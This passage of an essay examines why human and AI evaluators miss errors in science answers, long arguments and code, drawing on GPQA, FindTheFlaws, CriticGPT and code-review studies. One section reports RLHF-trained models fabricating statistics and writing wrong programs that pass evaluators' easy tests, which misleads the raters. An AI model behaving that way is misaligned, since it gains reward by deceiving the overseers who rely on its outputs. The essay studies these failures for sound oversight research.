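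A table of answers has weaknesses that a calculation lacks. It is useless for a question it doesn't contain, much as the master's chunks were useless on a random board. If an entry is wrong, looking it up again will not reveal the error. Tables also quickly become too large. A doctor would need over a billion entries to store a verdict for every combination of 30 yes-or-no findings. Experts must therefore store partial results and reason from those, which fits the view that recognition makes search possible.

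### Whether the distinction collapses

The two causes of failure can seem like one, because a knowledge gap could be described as a derivation the judge hasn't done yet, and a reasoning limit as a fact nobody has told the judge.

This is wrong for facts that no one could derive from what the judge has, such as the amount of a cash payment that nobody recorded. It is also misleading for a judge who has every fact. An adviser can turn a long calculation into a single fact by telling a chess player that a certain move wins, but the player has to trust the adviser unless they can follow the calculation themselves. When the adviser is the AI whose answer is in doubt, the judge is there to check the answer without having to trust the AI.

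Between these extremes, the right label depends on who is judging and how long they have:

| What the verdict depends on | Novice with half an hour | Novice with a year to study | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| The block is still moving when the forces balance | Probably out of reach | A derivation | A stored fact |
| A certain chess move wins | Out of reach | Perhaps a derivation | Recognition, then a short calculation |
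| The amount of an unrecorded cash payment | Out of reach | Out of reach | Out of reach |

The distinction between missing knowledge and limited reasoning still holds, but it depends on the judge and the time allowed, because an expert can recall what a novice has to derive. Once an experimenter fixes the judge and the time, the test works as before. GPQA fixed the judges and roughly the time, but gave nobody the missing fact or a longer deadline. A follow-up could give some non-experts the name of the relevant principle, give others a week, and compare their scores. If the name were enough for most questions, GPQA would mainly test knowledge for people with their training. If they needed the week, the questions would depend more on reasoning that specialists have already done.

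The answer would also show how much a short consultation with an expert can help. An expert's stored step helps a novice only if the expert can put it into words and the novice can use it. Anderson notes that people stop reciting rules as their skill develops, so an expert may know that a solution is wrong before being able to say why. Michael and colleagues raised a similar doubt about debate, where an honest debater may have an intuition but no quotation to support it.

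### What recruiting an expert buys

Experts are most obviously useful when time is short. A reviewer with four minutes for each answer can't derive anything difficult and has to rely on what they recognise right away. But expertise doesn't make every judgement faster. The PhD students in the sorting experiment took 45 seconds per problem on the first attempt, while the undergraduates took 30. Chi and colleagues suggest that the PhD students were working out which law applied before sorting. A reviewer who notices that a question is harder than it looks may need longer than one who doesn't.

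Experts also recognise what kind of problem they have. One of the physicists in Chi and colleagues' study had usually thought of a law that might apply after reading a fifth of the problem. In GPQA, a specialist who got a question on quantum computing wrong explained that the natural impulse was to start calculating, but that a solver could have ruled out options that broke a basic condition, roughly that the probabilities must add up to one. A judge who knows that condition can reject an answer that breaks it without checking the algebra behind it.

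The third benefit of expertise is knowing what to search for. Only GPQA's experts, not its non-experts, were likely to know which words to type into a search engine. The novice with the spring problem would search for the formula for a spring and find it, but would have to recognize that the problem involves conservation of energy before searching for that. This may be why searching works better for checking ordinary claims, which usually contain the words to look for.

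Without an expert, a judge can look for signs that an AI is struggling. Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*, built a program that scores written reasoning on features such as hedging, self-questioning and whether repeated attempts converge. Without verifying any of the steps, it does about as well as or better than more complicated detectors on a group of tests that includes GPQA Diamond. But this depends on wrong answers looking hesitant, and the wrong solution to the spring problem is only two lines long and written confidently.

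GPQA cost about $120,000 to produce, or about $220 per question, and its specialists earned almost $100 an hour on average. At that rate, 15 minutes of checking costs about $25, so checking a million answers during training would cost about $25 million. A developer who can afford expert judgement only for a sample has to decide which answers need it, and deciding can itself take expertise.

### Where expertise runs out

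Experts have an advantage only within their own field, and the fields are small. The people who scored 34% on GPQA were scientists answering questions outside their fields. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), physicists checked the physics problems used to test AI models, and the organisers still matched each problem to someone from the right subfield. Rein and colleagues' experts agreed with the question's writer only 65% of the time, partly because even people in the same specialty know different things.

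Practice can also mislead experts. In the Einstellung effect, people keep using a method that has worked before and miss a better one. Anderson explains this as a skill that transfers perfectly to a problem it doesn't suit. In such cases, a novice who has to think the problem through may have an advantage over the expert.

The people who write the questions also make mistakes, as do those who answer them. GPQA Diamond requires experts to agree with the writer, but they can agree for the wrong reasons. The share of its questions with a single correct answer is therefore between 74% and 100%, and probably near the top of that range. The physicists who checked other benchmarks found problems that lacked a necessary condition and reference solutions that were wrong, so before their audit a model could lose marks for a correct answer.

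Projects that depend on experts have responded by adding more of them. *HLE-Verified* (2026) revised Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many disciplines. It recruited specialists, most of them with master's degrees or PhDs, and sent disputed questions to reviewers with doctorates. If several strong AI models all failed a question, experts might also re-examine it in case the official answer was wrong. This is a sensible use of the experts' time, but it can't catch a mistake that the models share with the person who wrote the question.

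*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* uses the pattern of many models' answers to find questions whose official answers may be wrong. The method flagged six of the 165 GPQA Diamond questions it covered. On these, weak models answered almost at random, while stronger ones tended to choose the same option, which differed from the official answer. The paper suggests that the stronger models were misled by a plausible wrong option, but the same pattern would appear if they were right and the official answer was wrong. No suitable expert was available, and non-experts could not reliably tell which explanation was correct, so the auditors counted every official answer in GPQA as correct.

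## Why evaluators miss errors in code and long answers

Judges of programs or long written answers have to find a mistake that could be in any of dozens of lines, usually without a reference answer. Several experiments recorded judges' actions as well as their decisions, which gives some clues to why they missed errors.

### Three minutes for a story, ten for a program

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how often people approved wrong answers before and after a model had learned from human-style feedback. In RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), developers usually train a reward model to imitate people's ratings, then train the main model to score well with it.

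In the reading task, a small Llama 2 model chose between two answers to a question about a QuALITY story and argued for its choice. Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students, had the story in front of them and three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten computer science or electronic engineering students had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a problem, and could run it on their own inputs.

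| Task | Wrong outputs approved before training (%) | After training (%) | Rise (percentage points) | Relative rise (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward based on judgements of similar arguments | 41.0 | 65.1 | 24.1 | 59 |
| Stories, reward based on general chatbot preferences | 46.7 | 70.2 | 23.5 | 50 |
| Programs | 29.6 | 47.9 | 18.3 | 62 |

The paper's abstract reports increases of 24.1% and 18.3%, but these are percentage points, and the relative increases are more than twice as large. Training barely changed how often the models were right.

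People did not become less careful. They used the full three minutes on the stories before and after training, and on the programs they spent slightly longer after training (558 seconds, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

When judging answers about the stories, evaluators trusted evidence the model had made up. One wrong answer, about who gains from free access to research, came with invented economic statistics, and the evaluator wrote that "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". The untrained model also invented evidence, but some of it was nonsensical, and some of its arguments began in favor of one answer and ended in favor of the other. Evaluators noticed these contradictions. After training, the arguments were more consistent, so evaluators had to check them against the text, and they had only three minutes to do so. This time limit probably explains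 why they missed the errors, but Wen and colleagues did not test whether more time would have helped.

In a pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 easy tests per program, avoiding awkward inputs such as very large numbers. Wen and colleagues therefore rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, as a stand-in for human approval. After this training, the model's wrong programs could pass all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, whereas before training they typically failed the first one.

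Evaluators also looked for familiar mistakes, such as code that reads past the end of a list, but the trained model made fewer of these. Its wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied even more on their tests. They had the problem, the program and a way to run it, which suggests that they lacked time or reasoning more than facts, although knowing which inputs tend to break a program is also a kind of expertise.

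### A reward model that never saw the story

Later work has cast doubt on how well this experiment represents ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward model for the story task was given the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the story. Without the story, it could not check the argument and could reward it only for sounding right. The model being trained was given only about a tenth of an average story. By GPT-4o's assessment, that was too little to determine the answer in 86% to 88% of cases.

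Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with a newer Llama model, step-by-step reasoning and the full story for both models. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they no longer saw reward hacking, where reward rises while accuracy falls. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, yet the reward hacking did not return. The missing text therefore explains why the model couldn't learn to judge correctly. It can't fully explain the reward hacking, although Chandna and colleagues say it does.

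Wen and colleagues reply, in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, that cutting long texts is common in practice and that real raters don't have time to read long sources either. That fairly describes many raters, but their own evaluators had three minutes with the story, so the reward model had less information than the people whose judgments it was meant to represent.

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming model. They found that about a third of the programming problems were also cut short, and that a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code, but they doubt this explains most of the programming result. People approved more wrong outputs after training, but the experiment is much weaker evidence that ordinary training has this effect.

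### Long answers with marked errors

Wen and colleagues asked judges only for a verdict, so a judge could reject a wrong answer without finding the real error. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of answers in which experts marked or described the errors.

*FindTheFlaws* consists of five datasets, one of which covers law, surgery and Lojban. GPT-4 wrote the medical exam answers, mostly to questions it got wrong. For graduate science, experts revised flawed answers to GPQA questions to make the answers as deceptive as possible. Judges had to say whether each answer, or each sentence, was correct, and identify the error if it was not.

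The table gives results from the version that Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) presented at the AAAI conference on AI. F1 here measures how well judges recognised correct items. The newest models tested, o3 and Claude Opus 4, date from spring 2025.

| Material | Experts, F1 | Best model, F1 | Experts identified the error (%) | Best model identified the error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam answers | 0.55 | 0.94 | 34 | 80 |
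| Surgery, by sentence | 0.94 | 0.94 | 85 | 82 |
| Law, by sentence | 0.91 | 0.90 | 59 | 82 |
| Lojban, by sentence | 0.92 | 0.90 | 87 | 87 |
| Python programs | 0.98 | 0.98 | – | – |
| Arguments about those programs | 0.89 | 0.97 | 60 | 77 |
| Mathematics and related subjects | – | 0.87 | – | 87 |
| Graduate science | – | 0.80 | – | 69 |

The expert scores vary in reliability. The surgery scores come from a majority vote of three clinicians, and the Lojban scores come from one expert who judged 20 arguments. The Python scores measure how much one programmer agreed with another. Mathematics and science have no human scores.

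In the medical set, clinicians approved 56% of the flawed answers. This may be partly because they disagreed with the official answers, which their own answers matched only 54% of the time. One question describes a woman taking a drug to prevent blood clots and asks which clotting factor comes first in the pathway the drug affects. GPT-4 chose factor X, which some newer drugs target. But her blood tests show a raised prothrombin time, which points to a different pathway that begins with factor VII. A reader without medical training can see this result but won't know what it implies.

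Judges often rejected a flawed answer without finding the error. GPT-4o rejected 75% of the flawed science solutions but identified the first error in only 41%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejected 96% of the flawed solutions, but it also rejected 62% of the correct ones, so it may have caught many errors by rejecting most solutions, without understanding what was wrong.

### A rule of grammar and a line of algebra

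In one Lojban question, a model had to say which of two strings of words was grammatical. It chose the right one but explained its choice wrongly, treating "ku tunba" as a phrase. In Lojban, "ku" is a terminator, a word that closes a phrase much like a closing bracket, so it can't begin one. Someone who knows no Lojban could study the explanation carefully and still miss the error, but could reject the explanation at once if an expert told them the rule.

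In one mathematical example, *a* \* *b* means *a* + *b* + 3. The flawed solution claims that this operation isn't associative, meaning that it matters which pair is combined first. It correctly works out (*a* \* *b*) \* *c* as *a* + *b* + *c* + 6. It should compare this with *a* \* (*b* \* *c*), but it uses *a* + (*b* \* *c*), with an ordinary plus sign in place of the first \*.

A judge can find the error by trying the numbers 1, 2 and 3. Combining 1 and 2 gives 6, and combining 6 with 3 gives 12. Combining 2 and 3 gives 8, and combining 1 with 8 also gives 12, but the flawed solution would have 1 + 8, or 9. The definition of the operation is on the page, so a judge who knows what "associative" means only needs to carry out the steps.

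Judging Lojban therefore mainly tests knowledge of rules, while judging mathematics mainly tests inference. But a Lojban judge must also apply the rules to a string of words, and many of the mathematical problems require knowing a theorem.

The models' results don't separate the two causes either. On Lojban, o3 identified 87% of the errors, matching the expert, while the smaller o3-mini identified 72% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 62%. o3 may know more Lojban than o3-mini, reason better, or both.

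### Bugs that critics find and invent

One proposed remedy for missed bugs is to have an AI critic comment on the code before a person judges it. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to write these comments. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and described each one, so the researchers knew which bugs a good review should find.

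The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python, took about 50 minutes per program, and could run the code and consult manuals. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the reviewers did, even though the contractors had tried to choose bugs that a critic sometimes missed.

McAleese and colleagues read the human reviews to find out why reviewers missed bugs. They attribute the misses mainly to reviewers making fewer comments, then to their not knowing particular Python libraries, and lastly to the difficulty of the bugs. These causes roughly correspond to low effort, a knowledge gap and a reasoning limit. The ranking is the researchers' impression and isn't based on counts. Still, it suggests that access to a manual is not enough, perhaps because a reviewer has to suspect a library function before looking it up.

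One comment from CriticGPT raised two problems with a program, one that a reader can find by reasoning and one that requires outside knowledge. The task was to open a file only if it was inside a directory called "/safedir", and ChatGPT's program checked whether the file's path started with that name. CriticGPT wrote that a directory with a similar name could pass the check, and a reader can work out from the code that "/safedir2" would. CriticGPT also mentioned symbolic links. To see why they matter, a reader has to know that a link inside the directory can lead to a file outside it. The function that CriticGPT recommended compares only the text of the two paths, so it would block the similar name but not the link, unless the program first found where the link led.

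CriticGPT reported trivial or non-existent problems more often than people did, though less often than ChatGPT. Critics that made more claims caught more real bugs but also reported more false ones. When human reviewers started from CriticGPT's comments, they caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer false ones. They often deleted comments and less often added any, so they helped mainly by filtering.

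The researchers also ran a critic on ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called flawless. When the critic reported a problem, a person who reviewed it substantially lowered the rating 24% of the time. Without a critic, a second rater gave a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time. This comparison somewhat overstates the critic's benefit, because the 24% covers only answers in which the critic had reported a problem.

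#### Conventions that reviewers don't know

In *The Specification as Quality Gate*, Zietsman (2026) planted bugs in short Python functions and had AI models review each one five times. Claude caught all five textbook bugs every time, including a wrong stopping point in a search loop. Detection was much less predictable for bugs that broke an unstated professional convention. One function estimated interest rates between two dates by a method that bond traders don't use. In all five reviews, Claude questioned whether the data were in order and missed the real problem.

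Another function swapped the fuel reserves for two kinds of aircraft, giving jets 45 minutes and piston aircraft 30. Claude misidentified the swapped figures as the official rule in all five reviews, while Gemini caught the mistake every time. The tests are small, and Zietsman chose the bugs to illustrate a point. Still, Claude's five identical mistakes are consistent with missing knowledge, which repeated checks can't supply. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) similarly concludes that some domain-specific bugs still need a person.

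#### More effort from the same reviewer

*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested how extra reasoning affects AI review of 90 real changes to Django, a Python web framework. All 90 had passed a benchmark's ordinary tests, but stricter tests and a manual check showed that 55 were wrong. Three Claude 5.5 models reviewed each change at low, medium and high effort. They could read the code and run their own tests, but could not search the web.

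| Reviewer | Wrong changes accepted, low effort (%) | Wrong changes accepted, high effort (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Opus | 67 | 45 |
| Sonnet | 65 | 49 |
| Haiku | 78 | 51 |

With more effort, Opus wrongly accepted 25 changes instead of 37. Extra effort adds no outside facts, so the 12 errors it corrected look more like the result of reasoning limits than knowledge gaps, although running more tests can also reveal a fact about the code. The remaining 25 could have either cause. For 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the users' description of the problem may not have required what the stricter test checked, so some reviewers who accepted them may have lacked only knowledge of what Django's developers wanted. Without these 32 changes, the data no longer show a clear benefit from effort.

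The reviewers rejected correct changes in only 27 of 315 reviews. Most of the complaints in those 27 reviews were about behaviour that the developers' official fix also has. A reviewer who raises a false alarm about code can therefore be right about what the program does and wrong only in calling it a defect.

Human reviewers don't necessarily use extra time well. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) tracked software engineers' eyes during code review and found that they looked longer at code labelled as AI-written but reviewed it no more thoroughly.

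### Sorting missed errors by cause

In the debates over hidden stories, researchers tagged the causes of wrong verdicts by reading transcripts after they knew the answers. A more direct method is to run the test for telling the two causes apart on new judges. The procedure has four steps:

1. A specialist describes each missed error, the place where it occurs and the most relevant fact that the original judge might have lacked.
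2. New judges review the same output in separate groups. One group gets the fact, another learns which step is faulty but not why, and another gets much more time. A control group works under the original conditions.
3. A judge has caught the error only if they reject the output and say what is wrong with it.
4. Other judges review correct outputs with the same kinds of help, including a true fact that changes nothing and a hint about a step that is sound.

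Each group needs its own judges because a judge who has been given a fact or a hint can't forget it. Asking the original judge to look again would also suggest that the first verdict was wrong. The control group shows how many errors new judges catch without help, so that those catches aren't credited to the help.

#### One symptom, two bugs

A program from *FindTheFlaws* is supposed to print the heights of the three tallest of ten mountains. It sorts the heights correctly, but a reader can see in the code that its loop skips any height equal to the one before. If the tallest mountains are 900, 900 and 800 metres high, it prints only 900 and 800.

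Now imagine a version with a correct loop that loads the heights with a company's own library function. The function silently removes repeated values, and its documentation doesn't mention this. If the next mountain is 700 metres high, the program prints 900, 800 and 700. Both versions mishandle ties, but one would expect different help to work:

| Help given to a judge who missed the bug | Loop error | Undocumented library behaviour |
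|---|---|---|
| "The loading function removes repeated values" (for the loop error, "it keeps them") | Probably still missed | Caught |
| The faulty line, with no explanation | Probably caught | Suspected, but not explained |
| More time to read | Probably caught | Missed |
| More time, and permission to run the program | Caught if the judge tries a tie | Caught if the judge tries a tie |

The last row shows why the conditions must specify whether judges can run code. If they can, a test can reveal what the documentation leaves out, so missing the library bug would look like a problem of time. A beginner could also miss the loop error because of a knowledge gap, if they don't know the Python command that skips to the next item.

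Even pointing at the loop may not be enough to catch the error. In one argument about this program, GPT-4 called the check for equal heights unnecessary but did not work out the consequence of this faulty step, and still concluded that the program was correct.

#### Forty missed errors

The figures in this example are invented. A company collects 40 errors that its reviewers missed and gives each one to three new judges in each of the four groups, for 480 reviews in all. An error counts as caught in a group if at least two of its three judges explain it. The control group catches six, which were probably slips by the original reviewers. The other 34 divide as follows:

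| Fact supplied | Faulty step pointed out | More time | Errors | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caught | Missed | Missed | 11 | Knowledge gap |
| Missed | Caught | Caught | 7 | Reasoning limit that time can overcome |
| Missed | Caught | Missed | 4 | Reasoning limit, mainly in finding the place |
| Caught | Missed | Caught | 3 | A fact the judge could derive or discover |
| Caught | Caught | Missed | 4 | Unclear: either kind of help was enough |
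| Missed | Missed | Missed | 5 | Both causes at once, or a mistaken label |

The full patterns are more informative than the totals for each kind of help. Facts fixed 18 errors, hints 15 and time 10, which adds up to 43 although there were only 34 errors, because 14 errors could be fixed by either of two kinds of help. For the errors in the last row, the company could give another group both the fact and the hint, which would help to separate errors with two causes from mistaken labels.

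Forty errors are also too few for precise conclusions. The 11 clear knowledge gaps are 28% of the set, but the true share could easily be anywhere from 16% to 43%.

#### A hint is also a warning

Pointing to a step shows the judge where to look, but it also reveals that someone thinks there is an error. Giving hints on correct outputs as well makes it possible to measure the effect of this warning. Suppose judges reject 4 of 40 correct outputs without a hint and 12 of 40 when the hint points to a sound step. Suspicion alone has then led them to reject another fifth of the outputs. If the company had counted every rejection as a success, hints might have seemed to fix 22 of the 34 errors instead of 15. Requiring judges to explain the error removes most of this effect, though they may still guess the explanation.

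Supplying a fact can have the same effect, because mentioning that a function removes repeated values suggests that repeated values matter. The company could hide the fact among several other true statements about the library, though judges would then have more to read. The fact must also leave out the conclusion, since "the function removes repeated values, so ties come out wrong" supplies the reasoning too. Even tiny clues can matter. One of Zietsman's functions contained an unused line that loaded a tool for handling time differences. When he removed it, one AI reviewer's successes fell from five out of five to two out of five.

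#### When specialists disagree

The procedure depends on specialists to identify the error, and they don't always agree. For *FindTheFlaws*, two programmers agreed on 96.6% of the Python programs. Half the programs were flawed, so chance agreement was about 50%. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. Here it was (96.6 − 50) ÷ (100 − 50), or 0.93. Kappa was 0.66 for Lojban sentences, 0.58 for surgery and about 0.5 for law and the medical exam answers.

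Specialists find it even harder to agree on what an error is than on whether there is one. When an argument's verdict on a program was right but its reasoning was bad, two programmers identified the same flaw only 26% of the time. In mathematics and science, people can disagree about where the first error is because a misleading statement may still be technically true. A hint based on one specialist's choice could direct judges to a line that another specialist would consider correct.

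Some of the five errors that no help could fix may therefore not be errors. Rechecking only those five could only make the judges look better, and would miss any mistaken labels among the other 35. Shen and colleagues avoided this by rechecking all 90 of their labels, whether or not the AI reviewers had disagreed with them. They changed 11 labels, eight from wrong to correct and three from correct to wrong.
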